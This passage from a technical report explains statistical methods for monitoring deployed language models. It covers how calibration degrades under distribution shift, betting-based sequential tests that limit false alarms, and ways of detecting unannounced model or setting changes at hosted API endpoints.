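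Afrin and Shihab also tested whether a change in accuracy could predict when a correction would fail. The change correlated only weakly with the effect of Platt scaling, at 0.25, and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Both uncertainty ranges included zero. One of their constructed examples helps explain why. A judge gives half the answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the rest 0.75, and both probabilities are accurate. If the two groups' accuracies then swap, overall accuracy stays at 50%, but the mean Brier penalty rises from 0.1875 to 0.4375, and the whole rise is excess.

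No method can guarantee calibration on a new task without either graded answers or assumptions about that task. Suppose that the new inputs all look the same, and that the true probability of a correct answer could be either 0.25 or 0.75. The ungraded data are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same probability in both, and that probability will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

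### Confidence methods on new languages and subjects

Less drastic shifts can also undo a correction. Zollo and colleagues tested their agreement-based method, BASC, with calibration questions from one dataset and test questions from another. One version of BASC recalibrates token probabilities, and a second first learns a new confidence score from the model's activations. The table gives the ECE, averaged over models.

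| Confidence | Maths, same datasets | Maths, other dataset | General questions, same datasets | General questions, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Recalibrated token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

The error of the raw token probabilities was nearly the same whether or not the calibration and test datasets matched. Since these probabilities use no calibration data, this suggests that the test questions were equally difficult to calibrate in both settings. Recalibration more than halved the error on mathematics when the datasets matched, but increased it when they differed. On general questions, recalibration reduced the error in both settings, but by less when the datasets differed.

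Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement changes from one dataset to another. A mathematical problem has the same correct answer whichever dataset contains it, so this change looks more like hidden miscalibration exposed by an input shift than like conditional shift. The learned score may have held up better because activations contain information that separates problems with the same token probability. The shift did less damage across groups of languages, where both versions had an ECE of about 0.08, compared with 0.135 for the raw token probabilities.

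Training a model to state its confidence does not remove the problem either. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on science and general knowledge. On two of the three test sets, its method had a lower ECE than the strongest competing method in which the model states a single confidence, but calibration on new subjects remained difficult.

Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers tend to become less accurate and less calibrated under shift, as LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. LeVine and colleagues then tested a reward model, which predicts which of two responses people will prefer and which developers use to train assistants. The model had been trained on English texts with summaries, and the researchers translated the texts, the summaries or both into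 French, Spanish and German.

| Text | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating only the text lowered accuracy but improved calibration. In another test, LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted random words in the summaries. As they damaged more of the summaries, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so calibration worsened. With heavy damage, confidence fell as well, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. Good calibration on new inputs is therefore weak evidence that they are familiar, because a model that is close to guessing can be well calibrated if its confidence is low enough.

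## Monitoring a stream while controlling false alarms

The tests described so far compare one planned batch of answers with a reference period or with the model's stated probabilities. False alarms accumulate if an operator repeats a test with a 5% false alarm rate every morning. If the daily results are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after 10 days, 79% after 30 and 99% after 90. Over a year, the operator should expect about 18 false alarms.

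Testing the whole log each day, instead of just the new answers, delays false alarms but does not prevent them. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that a standardised total such as Spiegelhalter's Z will eventually cross 1.96 even if every stated probability is right. Dividing the 5% among a fixed number of planned tests controls the overall false alarm rate, but for a year of daily tests it raises the cut-off for Z from 1.96 to about 3.8, and the guarantee covers only that year.

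*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false-alarm rates in a study of language-model graders. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. An e-process on the same data raised false alarms on 3%.

### Betting against a forecast

An e-process turns a test into a series of bets. Suppose the appliance firm's assistant states a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, and the operator suspects that only 75% are right. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary capital. After each graded answer, the capital is multiplied by 0.75/0.9, or 0.833, if the answer was right, and by 0.25/0.1, or 2.5, if it was wrong. If 0.9 is the true probability, the average factor is

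0.9 × 0.833 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1,

so the operator cannot expect to gain anything. Large capital is therefore evidence against the stated probability. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, uses the same kind of bet to test whether prediction intervals contain the outcome as often as they should.

Statisticians call each factor an e-value, which means a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality limits how often the running product can mislead. If the hypothesis is true, then

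Pr(the capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 20. An operator could stop betting as soon as the capital reached 20. If the capital got there with a probability above 5%, the average final capital would exceed the starting capital of 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible when the bets are fair and the capital can't go below zero. The guarantee covers the entire life of the monitor, so the operator can check after every answer.

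Here is a short invented sequence:

| Answers | Grades | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Right, right, wrong | 1.74 |
| 4–6 | Right, right, wrong | 3.01 |
| 7–8 | Right, wrong | 6.28 |
| 9–11 | Right, right, wrong | 10.90 |
| 12–13 | Right, wrong | 22.71 |

The alarm goes off at the 13th answer. If the operator had planned a single test of exactly 13 answers, the p-value for five or more errors would have been 0.006. The e-process gives a larger p-value of 1/22.71, or 0.044, because it has to remain valid no matter when the operator stops.

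The time to an alarm depends on the bet. If 75% of answers are right, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.092 per answer, so the capital reaches 20 after roughly 32 graded answers. If 87% are right, the assistant is still overconfident, but the capital tends to shrink, as it does with this bet whenever accuracy is above about 83%. A bet on 87% would make the capital grow, but it would take about 650 answers to reach 20.

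The operator can divide the initial capital among several bets, because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. With ten equal shares, a winning bet must reach 200 by itself, which takes the bet on 75% about 57 answers instead of 32.

The logarithm of each bet's factor is the logarithmic score's penalty for the stated probability minus its penalty for the alternative forecast. An alarm at 20 therefore means that the assistant's total penalty exceeds the alternative's by ln 20, or about 3 nats.

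The operator can also bet on excess inaccuracy directly. If the probabilities are right, the excess averages zero, so

1 + λ × excess inaccuracy

is a fair factor, provided that λ is small enough to keep it from going negative. For a stated confidence of 0.9, the Brier excess with λ = 2.08 gives exactly the factors of 0.833 and 2.5 above. This version keeps the weakness of the excess at 0.5, where every factor is 1 and the capital never moves.

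### Testing whether forecasts are calibrated

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) applies betting to forecasts of any numerical outcome. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

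The PIT has to be randomized for yes/no outcomes. If wrong answers are coded as 0 and right answers as 1, then at a stated confidence of 0.9, the PIT of a wrong answer is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1, and that of a right answer between 0.1 and 1. The PITs are uniform if 90% of answers are right, but if only 75% are right, a quarter of the PITs fall below 0.1.

Before seeing the next PIT, the operator bets by drawing a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 with an area of 1 under it. The factor is the curve's height at that PIT. If the PITs are uniform, the factor averages 1, so any such curve gives a fair bet. The earlier bet is a curve with a height of 2.5 below 0.1 and 0.833 above it.

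Arnold and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. Halfway through, she notices a strong bias. An ordinary p-value computed at that point is invalid, because the data influenced her decision to stop. If she waits, an opposite bias in the second half might cancel out the first. With an e-process, she can reject calibration as soon as the capital crosses the threshold.

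Under this definition, calibrated PITs are independent when each outcome is known before the next forecast. When outcomes arrive later, PITs close together in time can depend on each other, so multiplying all their factors may not give a valid e-process. An operator who waits weeks for technicians' reports needs a version of the test that allows for the delay.

In Valentin's robot experiment, software estimated a robot's position but ignored a steady drift, which could make its 90% regions too narrow. A monitor using this method with a threshold of 20 was run 20 times at each drift level, for 500 steps per run. It never raised an alarm under mild drift, but did so in 3 of 20 runs when the drift doubled and in 9 of 20 when it doubled again. Because most runs ended without an alarm even at the highest drift, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of calibration.

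A calibration test may also be unsuitable for detecting change in a deployed assistant. Commercial models are often overconfident from the start, and with enough grades and a suitable bet, the test will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed.

### PITMonitor and changes in calibration

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which tests whether the distribution of PITs has changed. Its null hypothesis is that all PITs are independent draws from one distribution, which need not be uniform. If an assistant has always stated 0.9 and been right 75% of the time, a quarter of its PITs have always fallen below 0.1. Arnold's test should eventually raise an alarm in this case, but PITMonitor should have at most a 5% chance of doing so.

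Because the normal distribution of PITs is unknown, PITMonitor ranks each new PIT among all those so far. If Rₜ is the rank of the t-th PIT and Vₜ is a random number between 0 and 1, it calculates

pₜ = (Rₜ − 1 + Vₜ) / t.

For example, if the 200th PIT has rank 190, pₜ lies between 0.945 and 0.95. Without a change, every rank is equally likely, so these values are uniform whatever the original distribution was.

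PITMonitor then bets that the next value will resemble past ones. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into bins (100 in the experiments) and starts each bin with a count of 1. If a bin holds 3% of the total count, a value that lands there multiplies the capital by 100 × 0.03 = 3. A value that lands in a bin with 0.5% halves the capital. PITMonitor updates the counts only after settling the bet, so the bet stays fair.

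Nobody knows when a change will start, and an early bettor may lose most of the capital before it happens. PITMonitor therefore divides the initial capital among bettors who start at every possible time τ, with a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)) for each. These shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on sum to 1. One line updates the total:

Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t + 1))),

where eₜ is the latest factor and M₀ is zero. Ville's inequality again gives a threshold of 20. Late starters need much more evidence. A bettor who starts at observation 2,501 has about one part in 6.3 million of the capital, and would have to multiply it by about 125 million to raise an alarm alone.

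Farran tested PITMonitor on a synthetic regression problem called FriedmanDrift. A neural network trained on 10,000 examples predicted a normal distribution for each outcome. Each of 10,000 test streams had 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The change was sudden, gradual over 500 observations, or local at first and then spreading in three stages. Farran compared PITMonitor with seven standard detectors at their default settings. The table below gives the share of changes detected and the mean delay in observations.

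| Detector | False alarms | Sudden | Gradual | Spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |

The other four detectors raised false alarms on more than 90% of streams. PITMonitor's detection and false alarm rates add up to 100%, so it apparently detected the change in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm.

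ADWIN, which compares averages over windows of adjustable length, did better on every measure in the table. However, its low false alarm rate was measured only on this problem, over 2,500 observations without a change, while PITMonitor's guarantee has no time limit. The experiment therefore supports the guarantee more than choosing PITMonitor for speed.

PITMonitor can also estimate when a change began. Its mean error was 1.2 observations for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. For spreading changes the mean error was 1,839, because PITMonitor tended to find the strongest stage of the change instead of its start.

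The ranking method makes late or brief changes hard to detect. New PITs join the set used for comparison, so if a change lasts long enough without an alarm, the ranks start to look uniform again. A long stable history also makes the histogram slow to adapt. Farran suggests fewer bins or periodic resets. An improvement in calibration can also trigger an alarm, so the operator has to compare the PIT histograms before and after the change to tell whether calibration improved or worsened.

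### Whether input shift alone can trigger PITMonitor

A change in the mix of questions can expose hidden miscalibration. When technical questions grow from 10% to 50% of the traffic, the uniform-confidence assistant's share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 23.3%. It still states 0.9 confidence every time, so the share of its PITs below 0.1 rises by the same amount. This changes the distribution of PITs, so PITMonitor can raise an alarm even though the model and the correct answers are the same.

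The well-informed assistant is calibrated on each kind of question, so its PITs stay uniform whatever the mix of questions. In general, the overall distribution of PITs is a weighted average of the distributions for each kind of input. A new mix changes this average only if those distributions differ.

An alarm therefore shows a change in overall calibration, not a change in which answers are correct. Which answers are correct can also change without raising an alarm. For example, if new rules made the uniform-confidence assistant less accurate on billing questions and a better manual made it more accurate on technical ones, the two effects could cancel and leave the PITs unchanged.

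Regular cycles can also cause false alarms. Suppose the uniform-confidence assistant gets more technical questions every weekend. Its PITs are then not independent draws from one distribution, even if the pattern has held for years.

### WATCH and mild input shift

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that adjusts for a new mix of inputs before testing. The monitor gives each graded observation a strangeness score, such as the distance between prediction and outcome. It then calculates a conformal p-value, which is the share of calibration scores at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. These p-values are uniformly distributed if nothing has changed. A betting process called a conformal test martingale accumulates evidence against uniformity.

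An ordinary martingale of this kind can raise an alarm for any shift, including a harmless one. WATCH also runs an input-only martingale, which scores each new input by its distance from similar earlier inputs. When this martingale crosses a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and uses it to reweight the calibration scores. From then on, the main martingale jointly tests the assumptions that the link between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and that the estimated weights are right.

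For example, suppose the uniform-confidence assistant is scored with the Brier penalty and 100 of its 1,000 calibration answers are wrong. Before reweighting, the p-value of a wrong answer lies between 0 and 0.1. After the move to 50% technical questions, reweighting by topic raises the wrong answers' share of the total weight to 23.3%, so the p-value of a wrong answer lies between 0 and 0.233. Since 23.3% of new answers are wrong, the p-values are uniform again, and the main martingale is not expected to grow.

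WATCH would thus correctly attribute this problem to the inputs, but the assistant would still be overconfident by 13 points. In the original method, reweighting also adjusts the prediction sets that users see. It doesn't adjust the confidence of an assistant that simply states 0.9, so the operator still needs to monitor overall calibration.

Prinster and colleagues interpret the two martingales as follows:

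| Input-only martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Input shift mild enough to adapt to |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Extreme input shift |
| No change | Alarm | Conditional shift |

The middle diagnosis is uncertain because a mild input shift combined with a conditional shift would give the same pattern. The last diagnosis depends on the input-only martingale detecting every relevant change in the inputs, even subtle ones.

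In an experiment with medical expenditure data, a harmless input shift began after 500 of 3,000 observations. On average over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm and the weighted one did not. In another experiment, some photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection were brightened. The weighted martingale stayed below its threshold under mild and moderate brightening, but raised an alarm when 70% of the images had the strongest brightening.

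For conditional shift, they compared the delay with that of a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which directly tracks how often prediction sets miss the outcome. The figures below are mean delays, measured in number of observations, for three methods that each have a guaranteed false alarm rate of 1%.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Tracking missed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
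| Medical expenditure | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
| Bicycle hire | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

Both martingales were more than three times as fast as the tracking method. Weighting did not make detection faster, so its benefit is fewer unnecessary alarms. Much of the speed advantage disappeared when the methods only had to maintain a long average time between false alarms. On the medical expenditure data, the delays were then 102 and 111 observations. The experiments used tabular and image data, not language models.

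### Vovk's separate tests for labels and inputs

Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, splits the evidence for a shift into label shift and concept shift without estimating weights. By "concept shift" he means a change in what the inputs look like for a given label, not, as in this report, a change in the right label for a given input. In his medical example, an epidemic that makes flu more common causes label shift, while a new strain with different symptoms causes concept shift.

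Vovk tests for concept shift by comparing each observation only with earlier ones that have the same label. A rise in the share of fault reports among the firm's messages from 5% to 30% doesn't affect this comparison, but if customers start describing faults differently, the new fault reports look unusual compared with the old ones. A separate martingale uses only the labels and detects changes in how common they are. If the two martingales use independent random numbers, their product is also a valid martingale, so the total evidence splits exactly into two factors, one for each kind of change.

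Vovk applied the method to a sequence of 9,298 handwritten digits whose distribution is known to change along the way. An earlier general martingale had grown from a starting capital of 1 to more than 10¹⁸. The concept-shift martingale reached about 10¹⁰, and the label-shift martingale exceeded the general one. The best product of a concept-shift and a label-shift martingale reached 5.16 × 10⁴³.

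On the same digits, some of Vovk's measures of strangeness gave stronger evidence for concept shift and weaker evidence for label shift than others did, so the size of each factor does not reliably indicate how large each shift was. Vovk also used the same random seed throughout, which breaks the independence condition, but he argued that the results barely depended on the seed.

Vovk notes that any feature with finitely many values can replace the labels, so the method is useful for separating input shift from conditional shift. The operator could use the topic of a question as the label and the Brier penalty as the strangeness score. Each penalty would then be compared only with earlier penalties on the same topic. An increase in the share of technical questions would make only the topic martingale grow, while a change in the firm's billing rules would make only the penalty martingale grow.

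As with reweighting, a change within a topic, such as the move from kettles to ovens, could still look like conditional shift.

### Applying these methods to language models

Observations from a conversation are rarely independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a discussion paper without experiments, points out that users adapt to earlier replies, search tools return new material, and feedback affects later prompts. Xie suggests treating the whole interaction as the unit, scoring it for a property such as reliability, and monitoring that score for a change given the past. After an alarm, the operator may have to suspend old calibration guarantees and rebuild them.

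The first bet in this section doesn't require independent answers. It remains fair if each stated probability is right given all earlier grades, a condition that duplicate log entries break. PITMonitor and WATCH make stronger assumptions about how the data were drawn. Limiting the number of answers per customer also reduces dependence here, but it doesn't remove seasonal patterns.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, monitor text and images without grades. At each step, software guesses when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to separate earlier observations from later ones. The classifier then scores the next observation, and the bet's return r is this score minus the average score on a calibration set from before the change. The capital follows

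Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λr),

with λ = 0.5 in the experiments. If a new message scores 0.8 and the calibration average is 0.3, the factor is 1.25. The software can revise its guess about what has changed after every observation, as long as it does not use the calibration set to do so.

The guarantee is weaker than Ville's, because the formula adds a new unit of capital at every step. A threshold of 20 means only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 observations. A firm that handles 10,000 messages a day and accepts about one false alarm a day would need a threshold of 10,000. The proof also holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, although 30 examples were enough in the researchers' tests.

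The experiments raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%, and the share of photographed birds with yellow bills from 17% to 64%. They also covered clinical notes drafted by an AI system, and doctors' edits to them, in the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors generally detected changes faster than those with a fixed measure.

In one version, GPT-4.1 mini proposed yes/no questions about what had changed. This version was the fastest adaptive monitor for the reviews and often identified the right subject. For the clinical notes, monitors that used embeddings were faster, probably because the update changed the notes in many ways at once. The proposed questions were still useful for showing, for example, that doctors had to restructure notes or delete unnecessary text less often.

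Such an alarm shows that the text has changed, but the answers may be no worse. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to detect only harmful changes. They train a second model to predict the main model's error from the input, then use graded data to choose a cut-off that separates high from low errors. In deployment, they track the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the cut-off and raise an alarm when that share clearly exceeds the original error rate plus a tolerance.

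The second model does not have to be very accurate. On four tabular datasets, its predictions explained less than 30% of the variation in error. Even so, usually fewer than a quarter of the cases it flagged after a shift had low error, and it found between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases.

The guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged inputs do not become more common. The method cannot detect conditional shift when the inputs stay the same, because the second model predicts the same errors as before.

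The method tests the average error since deployment, so it is slower to detect changes that happen late. Suppose 10% of the first 10,000 answers had high error, the rate then jumps to 30%, and the tolerance is two percentage points. The running average passes 12% only after more than 1,100 further answers, even if the operator knows the error of every answer.

A few human grades can fill part of the gap. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines them with labels from another language model. In its test, Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from several benchmarks, and from step 200 the researchers added prompts that it could not answer correctly. The combined labels gave quicker alarms, and more accurate labelling models tightened the risk estimate. Because the change was severe, the test provides little evidence about detecting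 a gradual decline.

The next table compares the requirements of the main methods.

| Method | Grades or labels for new data | Assumption about dependence | Reference data | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Yes | Forecasts calibrated given earlier results | None | Weather forecasts |
| Farran | Yes | Independent PITs from one distribution | None | Synthetic regression |
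| Prinster and colleagues | Yes, except for the input-only part | Independent observations | Labelled | Tables and images |
| Vovk | Yes | Order carries no information, at least within each label | None | Handwritten digits |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | Independent observations | Unlabelled | Reviews, photographs, AI-drafted notes |
| Amoukou and colleagues | No | Independent observations | Labelled | Tables |

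Of these six, only the method of Zhou and colleagues was tested on the output of a deployed language model, and it does not measure calibration. An operator who wants to detect both changes in the inputs and miscalibration will need at least two monitors. With two, the operator can keep the total false alarm rate at 5% by raising the threshold for each e-process from 20 to 40. For the bet on 75% accuracy, this raises the typical number of graded answers needed from about 32 to 40.

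## Telling a changed model or grader from changed traffic

Most of the monitors described so far can also raise an alarm after a model change, even if the customers and the correct answers have not changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X received replies from a version of Grok with altered instructions. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

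Judging by the scores, a model change can look like conditional shift. Suppose the appliance firm reads its assistant's confidence from the probabilities of "True" and "False", and this confidence is 0.7 for a group of answers, 70% of which are right. The vendor then halves the temperature it applies to the probabilities it reports. The confidence becomes 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.84, while the answers stay the same. The mean Brier penalty rises only from 0.21 to 0.23, but expected inaccuracy falls from 0.21 to 0.13, so the mean excess rises from 0 to 0.10.

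The fall in expected inaccuracy helps narrow down the cause, because a new refund policy would not produce it, and a new mix of topics would not produce it within a single topic. But easier-looking questions within the topic could, so the operator needs a more direct test.

### Replaying fixed inputs

The mean penalty on live traffic is

the sum over all inputs x of (share of x in the traffic) × (average penalty on x).

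A change in traffic alters the share of each kind of input. If the operator sends the same inputs every week, those shares are fixed and only the penalties can change. If the operator also compares the model's probabilities instead of its penalties, the grader and the correct answers no longer affect the result, so any change comes from the model or the way the vendor runs it.

"The same input" has to include everything the model reads. If the assistant reads the firm's manual before it answers, a new edition of the manual will change the reply to an old question. The operator can therefore run the test twice, once through the whole assistant and once by sending a fixed text straight to the vendor's model. If only the first result changes, the cause is probably in the firm's own instructions or documents.

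Replaying a fixed set of inputs cannot show how the model handles inputs unlike those in the set. When the firm starts selling ovens, its old questions about kettles will get the same probabilities as before, even if the assistant gets every oven question wrong. An update that affects only replies in French may also leave the results of an English test unchanged.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Hosted models return slightly different log-probabilities for identical requests, because the service processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests and may send successive requests to different processors. A difference between two replies' log-probabilities therefore doesn't show that the model has changed. To account for this variation, Chauvin and colleagues treat each log-probability as a random draw and compare averages.

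The software sends the single letter "x" as the prompt and requests one token of output. The service returns a short list of likely first tokens with their log-probabilities. The software repeats the request several times in each period (ten in the main experiments) and averages each token's log-probability. If a token is missing from one of the lists, it gets the lowest value in that list, since its true value cannot be higher. The test statistic, S, is the absolute difference between a token's averages in the two periods, averaged across all the tokens. For example, if two tokens averaged −0.40 and −1.30 last month and −0.45 and −1.15 this week, S is (0.05 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.10.

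A permutation test shows whether 0.10 is larger than chance would explain. The software pools the 20 replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.10, the p-value is 0.003. If run every hour at the 5% level, the test would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged model.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models further on 1 to 512 conversations, removed some of the weights or added random noise. The costs below are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

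| What the test compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals for the first two AUROC values overlap widely, so the clearest advantage of log-probabilities over the algebra test is their lower price. Log-probabilities were also much better for detecting the smallest changes, including a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, was hard to detect with any method. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step.

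An alarm from such a sensitive test is weak evidence of harm. Training a model for one step on one conversation is unlikely to make a difference that customers would notice, so an alarm is a reason to grade a sample of answers, but not to replace the vendor.

For more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues also sent the prompt hourly to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. An S of 1.0 means the probability of a typical listed token changed by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, and none occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

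No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers had contacted four providers about earlier cases. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. With the thresholds used, the 37 cases are unlikely to be due to chance, but small updates would have been missed, so the true rate could be much higher.

The test cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It can also miss a change that appears only later in a reply, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. The test needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

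### Prompts with two nearly tied tokens

If a service returns only text, an operator can set the temperature to zero and check whether the first token changes. For most prompts, one first token is far more likely than the rest, so a small update to the model doesn't change the output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead use prompts for which the top two first tokens are almost equally likely, which they call border inputs.

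Let z₁ and z₂ be the logits of the two tokens and T the temperature. The ratio of their probabilities is

e^((z₁ − z₂) / T).

When the two tokens' logits are equal, each token appears half the time. If an update raises one logit by 0.01, that token's share at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25%, and it would take hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its share becomes 99.995%, and a handful of replies is enough. If the logits had started two apart, the same update would have had no visible effect at the low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes ever easier to detect from a tied prompt and ever harder to detect from an untied one.

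The researchers found many exact ties, which in theory should be extremely rare. They attribute the ties to limited numerical precision and to variation between identical requests. To find them, they send random one-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one first token. This search found at least one border input at about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. A prompt tied on one model is hardly more likely than any other to be tied on a different model, so each model needs its own search.

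The software records 50 replies to each of five border inputs and later collects three more replies to each. For each input, it calculates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the token shares in the two samples. It then averages the distances over the five inputs. If two tokens are perfectly tied, three new replies will all agree by chance a quarter of the time. The distance is then 0.5, and otherwise 0.17, so the average for an unchanged model is about 0.25. If an update breaks every tie, the average rises to 0.5, and it can reach 1 if entirely new tokens appear.

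On altered versions of nine open-weight models, this test had an AUROC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative had an AUROC of 0.61 at that price, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints changed in this way. One change matched a public changelog entry from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two others, both involving DeepSeek-V3, may reflect a similar replacement. The researchers offer no explanation for the other five.

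The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the log-probability survey. The two surveys covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the higher rate does not show that changes have become more frequent.

Both rules for flagging live changes work best for updates that affect every request. The researchers mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault like this hits requests at random, a daily check of 15 replies would include at least one affected reply 93% of the time. But one or two odd replies out of 15 would rarely push the average distance above 0.5, and would be even less likely to keep it there for four days. An operator worried about partial faults would have to send more requests and look for rare outliers.

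### Calibration that fails under new settings

A change in settings can also invalidate a guarantee that the operator has already checked. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studies conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The operator records the probability that the model assigned to the right answer on each of many graded questions, then sets a cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities reach. The set for a new question includes every answer whose probability is at or above the cut-off.

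The guarantee holds only if the probabilities for the graded questions are comparable to those for the new ones. In inference-time model shift, inference settings change those probabilities while the questions and the trained model stay the same.

For instance, a model run at a temperature of 2 might give four answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.2, the set contains the first three. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model gives them 0.72, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.003, so the third answer drops out. The order of the answers and the model's accuracy have not changed, but the set now misses the right answer whenever it is third.

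Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters under 12 combinations of four temperatures and three levels of quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory). The table gives the share of sets that contained the right answer, averaged over the models. The target was 0.90, and for all the results in the table, the models ran with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5.

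| Questions | Cut-off from the same settings | Cut-off from other settings, mean | Cut-off from other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On a fourth set of questions, about actions on a mobile phone, the average effect was only a few points, and its direction varied. On DBpedia-14, the mean for individual models ranged from 0.795 to 0.946. Some models therefore included the right answer more often than intended, which usually means their sets were larger than necessary.

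Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either temperature or quantization is enough to cause the problem, but their experiments do not fully separate the two. In the test meant to isolate quantization, for example, they ran the model at a fixed temperature but took cut-offs from all the other combinations of temperature and quantization, most of which also had a different temperature.

Their simplest remedy is to calculate a cut-off for every combination that might be in use and apply the most cautious one. This restored the 90% target in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. A firm that runs its own model can instead record the settings with each answer and recalibrate when they change. A firm that uses a hosted model may learn of the change only from a replay test.

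### When the grader changes

The firm's penalties also depend on the grades, which we have so far assumed are accurate. But the grader is often another language model that a vendor can update.

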